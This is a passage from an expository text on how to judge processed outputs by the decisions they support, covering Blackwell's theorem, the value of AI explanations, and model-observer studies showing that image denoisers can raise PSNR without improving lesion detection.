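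Any benefit from processing must therefore come from the limits of the actual observer. Those limits are large compared with the ideal observer, who knows how common every possible image is with and without the disease and can do any calculation. An engineer checking an AI system's answer might badly need a mathematical proof that the ideal observer could do without, because its conclusion already follows from the axioms. The inequality also doesn't apply to new data, such as facts missing from the question that an AI system may find for the overseer by searching the web.

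Turgeman and Tirer work out how processing data can help a classifier that learns from examples. Their data are points in d dimensions from two equally common classes, each forming a round cloud with the same spread. The classifier estimates the two centres from N labelled examples per class, then assigns each new point to the nearer centre. It approaches the ideal classifier as N grows, but when N is small, its estimates of the centres contain noise from every dimension, including those in which the classes don't differ.

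They then compress the points to fewer dimensions, keeping the direction in which the classes differ. They prove that this lowers the (approximate) error rate for every finite N. These are the error rates their formula gives for 2,000 dimensions compressed to 1,000, when each centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint:

| Labelled examples per class | Error on raw data | Error on compressed data |
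|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Turgeman and Tirer show that a program can learn the compression from unlabelled examples, so it brings in knowledge that the classifier lacked. They found a similar pattern with noisy photographs. A denoiser trained on 15,000 clean photographs reduced the classifier's errors, but the benefit shrank when the classifier had very few or very many labelled photographs.

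The benefit of processing thus depends on who uses the result, and a step that helps weak observers in a test may harm strong ones. Li and colleagues found that denoising networks can remove information that matters for detecting a signal, even though developers train them to bring images closer to a clean reference. The next section covers such simulations and attempts to measure the information a limited observer can use.

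### When one output is better for every decision

The data-processing inequality compares an output with the data it came from. Two summaries by different AI systems are harder to compare, because neither is computed from the other. In 1951 and 1953, the American statistician David Blackwell published proofs of exactly when two signals can be ranked without knowing the decision.

Write σ(v | s) for the probability of seeing signal v when the true state of the world is s. Another signal σ′ is a garbling, or degraded copy, of σ if somebody could produce it by taking each v and replacing it at random according to fixed probabilities. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the formula:

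σ′(v′ | s) = Σ_v κ(v, v′) σ(v | s)

Here κ(v, v′) is the probability of replacing v with v′. It must not depend on s, because whoever degrades the signal doesn't know the truth. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients with a false alarm rate of 10%, and a clerk reverses a quarter of the results at random. The clerk's records are a garbling of the test, with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%.

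*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem as three equivalent conditions:

- σ′ is a garbling of σ, written σ′ = Kσ.
- An observer with σ can carry out any strategy that is possible with σ′.
- Every decision-maker who uses information perfectly does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever the prior probabilities and the payoffs.

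A garbling can't be better than the original, because anyone with the original could garble it themselves. Less obviously, if σ′ is not a garbling of σ, then σ′ is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof. Each strategy produces a probability of taking each action in each state, and these probabilities are the coordinates of a point. The points achievable with σ form a convex set. If σ′ is not a garbling of σ, some strategy using σ′ produces a point outside that set, and a flat surface separates the point from the set. The coefficients of that surface give the payoffs of a decision for which σ′ is strictly better.

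When there are only two states, such as sick and healthy, the theorem can be stated with ROC curves. One signal is at least as good as another for every decision when its ideal observer's curve never falls below the other's. If the curves cross, neither signal is better for every decision, which is why the choice between Detectors A and B depended on how harmful a miss would be.

Likewise, neither of Metz's two invented tests from the last section is better for every doctor if doctors see only a positive or negative result. Among the 1,200 patients, the more sensitive test gives 60 more hits and 60 more false alarms. It therefore suits a doctor who considers a miss somewhat worse than a false alarm, but not one who considers a miss somewhat less bad.

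For most pairs of signals, neither is better for every decision. One output can be better for every decision only if it contains everything relevant in the other, and two summaries, scans or explanations made by different methods rarely meet that condition. An evaluator who wants to rank them therefore has to name a task.

### Two summaries of one patient

Suppose a medical record contains 20 independent facts. Summary A keeps 19 of them but omits an allergy to penicillin. Summary B keeps only five, including the allergy. A score based on the share of facts retained would be 95% for A and 25% for B.

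Now suppose the doctor must choose between penicillin and another antibiotic. The right choice depends only on the allergy, which 30% of such patients have. A right choice has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0. With no summary, the doctor should choose penicillin and will be right 70% of the time. Summary A doesn't change this, because none of its facts bears on the allergy. With Summary B, the doctor is always right. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff over deciding without it, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.3.

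The ranking reverses if the doctor is instead choosing a drug dose that depends only on whether the patient's kidneys work properly. Suppose 40% of patients have poor kidney function and only A mentions it. Without a summary, the doctor can be right 60% of the time by assuming healthy kidneys. A raises this to 100% and is worth 0.4, while B is worth nothing. Neither summary is a garbling of the other, since nobody could work out the allergy from A or the kidney function from B.

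If a good outcome needs both the right drug and the right dose, either summary helps. The doctor would get both right 42% of the time with no summary, 70% with A and 60% with B.

These values assume a doctor who knows what the summary leaves out. Information never has negative value for an ideal observer, who can always ignore it, but a real reader can do worse with a summary than without one. Suppose the loss is 10 for giving penicillin to an allergic patient and 1 for giving the other antibiotic to a patient without the allergy. A doctor with no summary should avoid penicillin, for an average loss of 0.7. A doctor who assumes there is no allergy because A doesn't mention one will prescribe penicillin, for an average loss of 3.

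### What an explanation can be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this approach to explanations of AI predictions. They specify a decision problem by listing the possible states s, the possible actions a, the payoff u(a, s) of each combination, and the joint probabilities of states and signals. They then compute what they call the rational-agent benchmark:

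R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

For each signal v, the agent works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. R_V is the average payoff over all signals. The baseline R_∅ is the highest expected payoff the agent can get knowing only the prior probabilities, and the value of information is R_V − R_∅. For Summary B in the allergy example, R_V is 1, R_∅ is 0.7, and the value of information is 0.3.

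Their Proposition 1 states that if X is the input, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from the two, then

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

so the explanation adds nothing for the rational agent. They prove this with Blackwell's theorem. Anyone with X and Ŷ can compute Z, and anyone with all three can ignore Z, so each package is a garbling of the other. By the same argument, if the agent has everything the model had, the prediction itself adds nothing either.

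Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people use the available information imperfectly, and should find out how much better those people's decisions could be. An explanation might still make evidence easier to read, or help someone judge when a prediction is right. But a person with no idea how predictions and explanations relate to the truth could benefit only if the explanation stated the probabilities directly.

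They define three values, and illustrate them with a doctor who has a chest X-ray and must decide whether to order a biopsy:

| Value | How to calculate it | Chest X-ray result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Rational agent with the input, minus rational agent with only the prior | About 0.12 |
| Human-complementary | Rational agent with the input, minus rational agent with only people's unaided decisions | About 0.12 |
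| Behavioural | People with the explanation, minus people without it | No experiment |

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. It is worth checking before running an experiment, because if the input can't improve the decision, no explanation of it can either. In the example, a biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not doing one has a payoff of 0.5. The 0.12 is about a quarter of the baseline. The task is artificial, since the researchers chose the 0.5 for illustration and the disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from blood tests.

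The benchmark is also hard to estimate. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent who learned the diagnosis for each image separately would appear perfect. The researchers avoided this by grouping similar X-rays and checking the results on held-out cases. Grouping is a kind of processing and can only lose information, so an ideal observer might get more than 0.12 from the original images.

The human-complementary value was almost the same as the theoretic value, which implies that the human decisions carried little information for this choice. But no doctor faced the choice. The researchers inferred the decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, so the rule may be the reason the decisions carried so little information.

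They also tested four kinds of explanation. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. The other two each show a similar case, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. For the rational agent, the similar cases were worth more on their own than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth far less than the X-ray. None added much to the inferred human decisions.

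To estimate behavioural values, Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed earlier experiments on text. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. The 7-point gain came from highlighting random words, so much of the benefit may not have come from the explanations' content. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the effects ranged from −2 to 1 points. The explanations had almost no human-complementary value in that task, and the researchers argue that calculating this value beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result.

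The last test was an alignment audit. The researchers trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and the task was to say which model had produced a text. The explanations described the most active features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. The rational agent got nearly all the available value from three features. The judge, a language model standing in for a person, used only part of the information. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three and 4 points with five.

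Proposition 1 does not strictly cover this audit, because an auditor who sees only the input and output does not know which model produced them and so cannot compute its internal activity. A description of that activity adds information that could help even an ideal observer. The same is true for an overseer who sees an AI system's answer but not its internals. But an explanation that the system writes from the question and answer alone can help only by making them easier to use.

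How much an output adds also depends on what the observer already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI signal alone from its value jointly with the person's own information, and notes that standard benchmarks measure only the value alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which two signals are independent coin flips and the state is whether they match. The two signals together reveal the state, even though either one alone leaves the odds at 50–50.

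They also built two models that predict house prices with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two features that people in the experiment couldn't interpret. In principle, it could reduce the error of people's own guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other model. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have called the models equal.

### Accuracy, realism and decisions

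Similarity scores and human ratings of how good an image looks can conflict with each other as well as with the task. Suppose half of all noisy scans indicate an 80% chance of a lesion and the other half indicate a 20% chance. If 1 represents a lesion at full contrast and 0 represents no lesion, the restored image with the lowest mean squared error shows the average of the possibilities, a faint lesion at 0.8 or 0.2. Its error is 0.16, but it doesn't look like a real scan, which would show either a full-contrast lesion or none.

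To make realistic images, a program can instead draw either a full lesion or none at random, with the correct probability. Its images will show lesions exactly as often as real scans do, but the error doubles to 0.32. A doctor who understands the faint lesions can be right 80% of the time, compared with at most 68% using the realistic images.

For another task the realistic image is better. Suppose the diagnosis depends on whether two neighbouring pixels are equally bright, and the noisy data determine whether they match but not which pixels are bright. The image with the lowest error is the average of the possibilities, which is two grey pixels in either case, so it loses the information needed for the diagnosis. The realistic image, a random draw from the possibilities, keeps that information because its two pixels match exactly when they should.

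Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, study the general conflict between accuracy and realism. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the original. They measure perceptual quality by how far the statistics of restored images differ from those of real ones, which determines how well the best possible judge could tell them apart. P(D) is the smallest statistical difference that any program can achieve with distortion of at most D.

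They prove that P(D) never rises as D increases, and that it is convex, so reducing distortion sacrifices the most realism when distortion is already low. The first result is weaker than it sounds, because loosening the limit on distortion never rules out any programs. A stronger result applies when the damaged image doesn't fully determine the original and the distortion measure has a unique best estimate. Even if minimising that measure gives perfectly realistic images in one setting, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the noise can stop it from doing so.

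The price of realism has a limit, however. For squared error, drawing at random from the possible originals gives perfect realism at exactly twice the minimum error, as in the lesion example, so a program never has to give up more than 3 decibels of PSNR. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the whole curve for one common measure of realism:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the lowest possible error, and P* is the realism gap of the image that achieves it. The extra error grows with the square of the improvement in realism, so the first gains add little error.

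Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. No program had both the lowest distortion, on any of six measures, and the best perceptual score. Among the leading programs, those with less distortion had worse perceptual scores.

Liu and colleagues add the error rate of a classifier that reads the restored image. They conclude that distortion, perceptual difference and classification error can't all be minimal at once. But their theorem shows only that stricter limits on the other two never lower the classification error, which leaves open whether they raise it. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff* (2023) points out that these earlier trade-offs are not strict, and proves a strict one for images sent over a channel, where a lower transmission rate trades off against all three goals.

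*Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) reports that, in experiments on compressed pictures of digits, giving up a little realism or similarity to the originals greatly improved a classifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing restoration methods by classification error when the image is meant for recognition. They suggest skipping restoration and training a classifier directly on degraded images if the developer knows how the images were degraded.

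### When nobody knows the task or the payoffs

An evaluator of a general-purpose chatbot may object that its users face thousands of different decisions and that nobody knows how harmful their mistakes are. The usual reply is to evaluate the chatbot over a class of decision problems instead of one.

This works well when the state is a single yes-or-no fact and only the payoffs are unknown. Any such decision is equivalent to a weighted mixture of simple ones in which someone acts when the probability passes a threshold. Both papers by Guo and coauthors use Hu and Wu's (2024) result that if one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it is at least as good for every decision about that fact. The decision curves in the last section make much the same comparison across thresholds.

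Guo, Wu and colleagues tried this on five models that predict cardiac dysfunction from chest X-rays. On about 12,000 test images, they compared the models at thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer was best at every threshold and Inception v3 was worst, so choosing the best model would not require knowing the payoffs. The differences were small, though, and the ranking might be less consistent on another set of patients.

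If the order changes with the threshold, the evaluator needs another rule. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest using the lowest value over the class. That value is always zero if the class includes every threshold from 0 to 1, because someone who will act on the slightest suspicion has no use for information. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the range to thresholds that real users might hold, which still requires some knowledge of the payoffs.

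*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimising probability forecasts for one score, such as average squared error, can't guarantee good results for every user. It proposes measuring the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have, where regret is how much better the user would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. It also gives a forecasting method whose total regret grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average regret shrinks towards zero for all users at once.

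None of this helps when the evaluator doesn't know which fact will matter, as with the two summaries. Varying the payoffs for the allergy decision would not show that A is better for choosing a dose. The evaluator has to list the decisions that matter and estimate how often each arises. A score that counts retained facts also relies on such an estimate. It ranks A and B correctly if all 20 facts are equally likely to decide the case and equally uncertain, an assumption few doctors would accept.

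The estimate can be rough. If the decision depends on the allergy in some cases and on kidney function in the rest, B is the better summary only when the allergy matters in more than 57% of cases. An evaluator who knows only that kidney function matters at least as often as the allergy can therefore choose A.

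## Simulations with model observers

Once an evaluator has named a task, someone has to perform it on hundreds or thousands of outputs. Radiologists' time is expensive, and researchers can rarely compute the ideal observer exactly. Imaging scientists therefore often use a model observer, a program that makes the decision in place of a person or the ideal observer. In a simulation, they also know the ground truth. Much of the evidence that a cleaner image can leave a lesion no easier to find comes from such simulations.

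### The Hotelling observer

The Hotelling observer is the best observer that can only weigh pixels and add them up. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results, and reports a lesion if the total passes a threshold. The list of weights is called the template:

w = K⁻¹Δs

Δs is the average difference between images with a lesion and images without one. K is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies from image to image and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The same two quantities give the observer's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the gap between its average totals with and without a lesion, divided by their standard deviation:

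SNR² = Δsᵀ K⁻¹ Δs

If the totals follow normal distributions with equal spread, this SNR equals d′ and converts to AUC in the same way.

The K⁻¹ matters when pixels vary together. Suppose a lesion adds 1 unit of brightness to one pixel and nothing to its neighbour. Each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because patches of bright tissue usually cover both. An observer that reads only the first pixel has an SNR of 1 and an AUC of 0.76. The Hotelling template is (2.8, −2.2), so it subtracts most of the neighbour's brightness from the first pixel's, which removes much of the background they share. This raises the SNR to 1.67 and the AUC to 0.88.

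The Hotelling observer needs only averages and covariances, but the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For images of 64 × 64 pixels, it contains about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. Li and colleagues estimated theirs from 200,000 simulated images, far more than most medical datasets contain.

### Channels that imitate human vision

The usual solution is to first reduce the image to a few numbers. A channel is a filter that turns the whole image into one number. The channelized Hotelling observer applies the Hotelling formula to the outputs of perhaps ten channels. Ten outputs have only 55 distinct variances and covariances.

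*Approximating the Hotelling observer with autoencoder-learned efficient channels* (Granstedt, Zhou and Anastasio, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for choosing channels. Efficient channels keep as much of the relevant information as possible, to approximate the full Hotelling observer. Laguerre–Gauss channels, for instance, are efficient for smooth, round lesions. Other channels are meant to leave out information that people also lose.

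Cells in the primary visual cortex each respond to a limited range of spatial frequencies, meaning detail of a certain fineness. A common imitation is the difference-of-Gaussian channel:

C_j(ρ) = exp[−½(ρ/Qσ_j)²] − exp[−½(ρ/σ_j)²]

Here ρ is spatial frequency, σ_j sets the band for channel j, and Q sets the band's width. The value is zero at ρ = 0 and close to zero at very high frequencies, so each channel ignores overall brightness and very fine detail and passes a band in between. The model observer can't distinguish frequencies within a band. Some researchers also add random "internal noise" to the channel outputs, because people don't always give the same answer when they see the same image again.

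In *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT* (2018), Racine, Ryckx and colleagues used ten such channels to compare 68 hospital CT scanners. Staff scanned a plastic abdomen in three sizes, ten times each, with the settings they would use to look for liver lesions. For a lesion 5 mm across, the median AUC was 0.96 in the smallest abdomen and 0.83 in the largest. Two centres did badly on the smallest abdomen despite a high dose, because their image slices were too thick for such a small lesion. Comparing all 68 scanners with human readers would have been a huge amount of work.

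### Neural networks as observers

Researchers approximate the ideal observer by training a neural network on labelled images to estimate the probability that a lesion is present. With enough data and a large enough network, that estimate increases with the likelihood ratio, so the network ranks images as the ideal observer would. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, developed the version that Li and colleagues used. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) instead uses a technique that learns how probable images are by training a network to remove noise.

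A trained network may still fall well short of the ideal observer. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some*, compared the two on patterns whose ideal performance they could compute exactly. The network matched the ideal on regular stripes and on faces, but was far below it on certain complex textures. Granstedt and colleagues cite a comparison on simulated mammograms in which a channelized observer did better than a network when training images were scarce.

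| Observer | What it uses | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All the probabilities | Finding the upper limit; designing scanners |
| Hotelling | Averages and covariances | Replacing the ideal observer when it is too hard to compute |
| Channelized, efficient channels | The same, for a few channel outputs | Approximating the Hotelling observer with fewer images |
| Channelized, human-like channels | The same, often with internal noise | Predicting how well people would do |
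| Neural network | Whatever it learns from labelled images | Approximating the ideal observer or, with suitable training, people |

### How a denoiser can reduce error and hide lesions

A model observer might use a single feature, such as the average brightness of the spot where a lesion might be. The true value is 2 with a lesion and 0 without one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A denoiser halves the noise to 0.5 but shrinks the lesion's contrast from 2 to 0.8.

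On an image without a lesion, the mean squared error is now 0.5² = 0.25. On an image with one, it is 0.25 + (2 − 0.8)² = 1.69, because the lesion is too faint. If 10% of cases have a lesion, the average is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.69, or about 0.39.

| | Before denoising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (standard deviation) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lesion contrast | 2 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.39 |
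| SNR | 2 | 1.6 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The error falls by about 60%, but the lesion becomes harder to detect. Halving every reading would have reduced the error to 0.35 and left the SNR at 2, so the loss of detectability comes from shrinking the contrast by a larger factor than the noise.

This denoiser's error falls as lesions become rarer. It would be 0.26 if 1% of cases had a lesion, and it stays below the original error as long as fewer than 52% do. The AUC is 0.87 however common lesions are. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore favours this trade most strongly when lesions are rare and, for the same reason, when they cover few pixels.

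### A virtual trial with 4,800 heart patients

Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, looked for this effect in a virtual clinical trial, a realistic simulation in which digital bodies replace the patients, a simulated scanner replaces the real one, and a model observer replaces the doctor. The scan was myocardial perfusion SPECT, which uses a radioactive tracer to show how well blood reaches the heart muscle. Areas with poor blood supply take up less tracer. A lower dose of tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but makes the image noisier.

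The 4,800 virtual patients, half of them female, varied in body size, heart size and fat under the skin. The researchers based the tracer levels in different organs on 34 real scans. They divided the patients into four groups of 1,200 and gave half of each group a defect in the left ventricle. In two groups the defect was wide and had 50% contrast, with one group's in the front wall and the other's in the lower wall. In the other two groups it was narrower and had 25% contrast, in the same two places.

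The researchers simulated each scan at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it, then reconstructed the images with methods that hospitals use. For each of the 16 combinations of defect and low dose, they trained a separate convolutional network to turn low-dose images into normal-dose ones. They trained each network on 200 pairs of images by minimising mean squared error, and tested it on 400 other pairs. They then applied a channelized Hotelling observer with five human-like channels to a small square centred on where the defect would be.

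All 16 networks brought the images significantly closer to the normal-dose versions by both RMSE and SSIM. But the ROC curves before and after denoising almost overlapped, and the AUC did not change significantly for any defect at any dose. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that denoising "often degraded" detection, but their results support only the weaker statement that it never helped significantly and that the observer's SNR was lower afterwards for each type of defect. In some example images, a network had erased a real defect or created a false one.

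To find the cause, they rewrote the Hotelling formula. For any covariance matrix there is a set of directions (its eigenvectors) along which the channel outputs vary independently. If λ_m is the variance along direction m and α_m is the size of the average defect signal along it, then

SNR² = Σ_m α_m² / λ_m

Denoising reduced the variances λ_m, which alone would have raised the SNR, but it also reduced the signal α_m enough to lower the SNR overall. In the single-feature example, which has only one direction, α²/λ falls from 2²/1 = 4 to 0.8²/0.25 = 2.56.

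Yu and colleagues tested one common network design with one training objective, and they explicitly decline to draw conclusions about learned denoisers in general. They present virtual trials as a way to choose which methods to test with human readers.

The loss was much clearer in an earlier and simpler simulation by three of the same researchers. Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022), in *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, trained one network on two-dimensional images with round lesions, at a fifth of the normal dose. Denoising lowered RMSE from 0.056 to 0.030 and raised SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77, but it also lowered AUC from 0.805 to 0.665. It did not help with any of the 20 combinations of lesion size and contrast they tested. For the lesions with the highest contrast, the loss shrank as the lesions got larger, which suggests that the network was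 blurring fine detail.

### Deeper denoisers and weaker observers

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers in the denoiser. They simulated images with blurred, lumpy backgrounds and put a faint round signal at a known position in half of them. Every denoiser made the images look far better. A 3-layer network cut the RMSE from 75.4 to 13.1 and raised the SSIM from 0.37 to 0.94, while a 13-layer network brought them to 11.5 and 0.95. But the AUC of both the Hotelling observer and the near-ideal network observer fell as the number of layers increased.

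Linear networks make it possible to trace where information is lost, because the covariances can be calculated at every layer. On the noisy images, a version of the Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.638. In a 15-layer network, the AUC stayed at 0.638 at every reported layer before the last, where it dropped to 0.616. The last layer merges 32 internal images into a single output image, which loses some of the information the observer needed.

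The loss was greatest for small signals and was not statistically significant for the largest one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which counts every pixel equally and so gives a large signal more influence.

The effect of denoiser depth depended on the observer. The human-like channelized observer did slightly worse on denoised images than on noisy ones, but the denoiser's depth made little difference. An observer that makes little use of fine correlations between pixels loses less performance when a denoiser disturbs them. A very shallow network observer improved with a 3-layer denoiser, which did some of the processing that the observer could not. This improvement disappeared when either the denoiser or the observer was deeper. It is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which rules out a gain only for the ideal observer.

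Kc and Zeng (2024), in *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, tested whether a denoised CT scan at a quarter of the normal dose can replace a normal-dose scan. The two FDA researchers evaluated three conventional denoisers and five neural networks. On one patient's scans, six of the eight raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 decibels, and the best network raised SSIM from 0.83 to 0.94. The researchers then simulated scans of a test object with four faint discs. Detection from quarter-dose scans was about as good with denoising as without it, and remained worse than from normal-dose scans. If patients' scans behaved like those of the test object, a hospital that cut its doses because of the PSNR gains would have missed more small, faint lesions. That is uncertain, because the test object had a uniform background and the image-quality and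 detection scores came from different images.

### What studies from 2026 add

The denoisers in these studies were standard designs around 2020, and newer methods might do better. The 2026 studies still rely heavily on older designs, but they use more varied tasks, and their results are more mixed.

In *One Step Is Optimal*, Sereda and Jha (2026) inserted artificial lesions into real low-dose CT scans and tested three network designs, each with three kinds of training and three random starting points. The networks trained on full-dose images raised PSNR by about 4 decibels. For the lesions with the highest contrast, d′ fell in all 27 runs, by 7–8% on average. For fainter lesions, d′ barely changed, and it rose by about 2% for the networks trained on full-dose images.

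The fall matters less than it sounds because high-contrast lesions remained almost perfectly detectable. Their d′ was about 6 before denoising, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.9999 under the normal model, and the AUC was still above 0.9999 afterwards. There was also little room for improvement, since d′ was only about 2% higher on full-dose scans than on low-dose ones. The experiment therefore shows that a large gain in PSNR can have almost no value for a task, but it doesn't show that denoising does serious harm.

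*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied MRI scans made faster by collecting only part of the data. The observer had to say whether a small bright mark on a simulated brain was a line or two dots. With about a fifth of the data, a network called U-Net raised PSNR from 28.4 to 33.9 decibels compared with conventional reconstruction. It also helped the observer with the shortest marks, but AUC was still about 25% lower than with a full scan for 4 mm marks and 5% lower for 5 mm marks. With a sixteenth of the data, U-Net still had much better PSNR, but at most lengths the observer did no better with it than with conventional reconstruction. In one image U-Net turned a line into something like two dots, yet that image had better PSNR and SSIM than the conventional one.

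The largest reversal comes from photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound. Chen, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*, compared two learned methods with three physics-based methods, using simulated breasts. The better learned method had a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.327 for the simplest physics-based method. Both learned methods did well on lesions 10 mm deep but had the lowest AUCs of the five on lesions 20 mm deep, where the signal is weaker.

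Chen and colleagues also tested very dense breasts, a type absent from the training data. At one of the deep locations, the network with the lower error had little more than a third of the squared error of the simplest physics-based method, but its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the simple method. When the observer also had to find the lesion among four possible places, the area under the LROC curve was 0.44 for the network and 0.67 for the simple method. The researchers built and tested the observer on the same 45 pairs of images per location, which probably inflates all the AUCs.

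Together with the earlier work, these studies show that a gain in PSNR or SSIM doesn't indicate whether detection will improve, stay the same or get worse, and that the effect can differ between a shallow lesion and a deep one in the same organ. They do not show that learned processing usually harms detection.

### Usable information

AUC has a practical weakness in simulations, where tasks are often easy. Once it is close to 1, it can't distinguish a good image from a better one. Mutual information, from the last section, doesn't have this problem, but it describes what the ideal observer could learn. Usable information, or V-information, adapts it to a limited observer:

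I_V(X → Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is the image and Y is the correct answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the image, which is 1 bit if half the cases have a lesion. V is a family of observers, such as all networks with a certain design, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the best observer in the family uses the image. To estimate it, researchers train the observer, record the probability p it gives to the correct answer in each case, and average −log₂ p. If an observer always gives 50%, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the image provided no usable information.

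If V contains every possible observer, this quantity is ordinary mutual information, which no processing can increase. If V is a smaller family, processing can increase the quantity by putting the information into a form those observers can use.

A calculation with the equal-variance model shows the advantage of usable information over AUC. If half the cases have a lesion, raising d′ from 3 to 4 increases AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998, while the usable information for the best observer rises from about 0.76 to 0.91 bits.

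In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) tested the measure on brain scans from 1,113 healthy adults. They inserted artificial lesions, degraded the images to resemble those from a cheap low-field MRI scanner, and trained a U-Net to restore them. The observers were networks of five sizes. When AUC was not near its maximum, it had an almost perfect linear relation with usable information (R² of about 0.99). As the observers grew, AUC levelled off while usable information kept rising. In a three-way task (no lesion, one or two), two versions of an observer had accuracies of 96% and 97%, but usable information of 0.81 and 0.91.

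Some of that continued rise may not be real. Lu and colleagues computed usable information on the training images and AUC on separate test images, so larger networks could have scored higher on usable information partly by memorising. Usable information may also rise because probabilities become more accurate without changing any decision. That would help a doctor who weighs a 5% risk differently from a 20% risk, but not one who uses a single threshold and already has every patient on the correct side of it.

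The experiment also reproduced, on more realistic images, Li and colleagues' finding about weak observers. Restoration roughly doubled both PSNR and SSIM. In one of the three yes-or-no settings, it helped the smallest observers, while larger ones did better with the degraded originals, as measured by both AUC and usable information.

### What a simulation cannot show

A model observer with human-like channels is a hypothesis about how people perform a task, so researchers need to test it against people. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* treats expert readers' diagnostic performance as the standard that model observers have to predict. For *Predicting the quality of digital mammography*, researchers tuned their observer until it matched people's results in finding clusters of tiny calcium deposits.

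The observer in the heart trial also had this kind of support. Two studies, from 1999 and 2002, had found that it predicted human performance on heart scans at about a tenth of the usual dose. But those studies came before neural denoisers, which change the texture of the noise, and the trial went down to a twentieth of the usual dose.

The MRI study shows how a model observer can pass a validation test and still give misleading results. To keep the observer from detecting things people can't, Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained it only on marks that a human reader had identified perfectly. Four trained readers, none of them physicians, then viewed 640 pairs of images under each condition and chose the image in each pair that showed two dots. The share of correct choices equals the AUC.

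| Image | Human readers | Model observer |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, a fifth of the data | 91% | 95% |
| U-Net, a fifth of the data | 95% | 98% |
| Conventional, a sixteenth of the data | 89% | 95% |
| U-Net, a sixteenth of the data | 96% | 96% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept differences of up to 10 percentage points, and all four were within that margin. But with a sixteenth of the data, U-Net improved the readers' accuracy by seven points and the model observer's by only one. Yet the researchers concluded from the model observer alone that U-Net offered little or no advantage at that speed. The readers were probably the weaker observers, so they had more to gain from processing. A margin of 10 points is too wide to validate a comparison between methods that differ by seven.

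A model that stands in for human observers can also follow their average judgments but give scores that vary too little. In *Clinical and Deep-Learned Evaluation of MR-Guided Self-Supervised PET Reconstruction*, a network trained to score PET images followed the same trends as clinicians but gave a much narrower range of scores, which would make good and bad methods look more alike than they did to clinicians.

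The tasks are also simpler than those in a clinic. In most of these simulations, the observer is given the lesion's appearance and possible location, and only has to classify it as present or absent. A radiologist searches the whole image for several kinds of abnormality, often with the patient's history and earlier scans available. Channelized observers have difficulty when the location is unknown, and even the photoacoustic study had only four possible locations. The virtual patients also have flaws. Some of the simulated brains in the MRI study had broken or jagged skulls, and there were too many images for the researchers to find them all.

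### AI judges and simulated users

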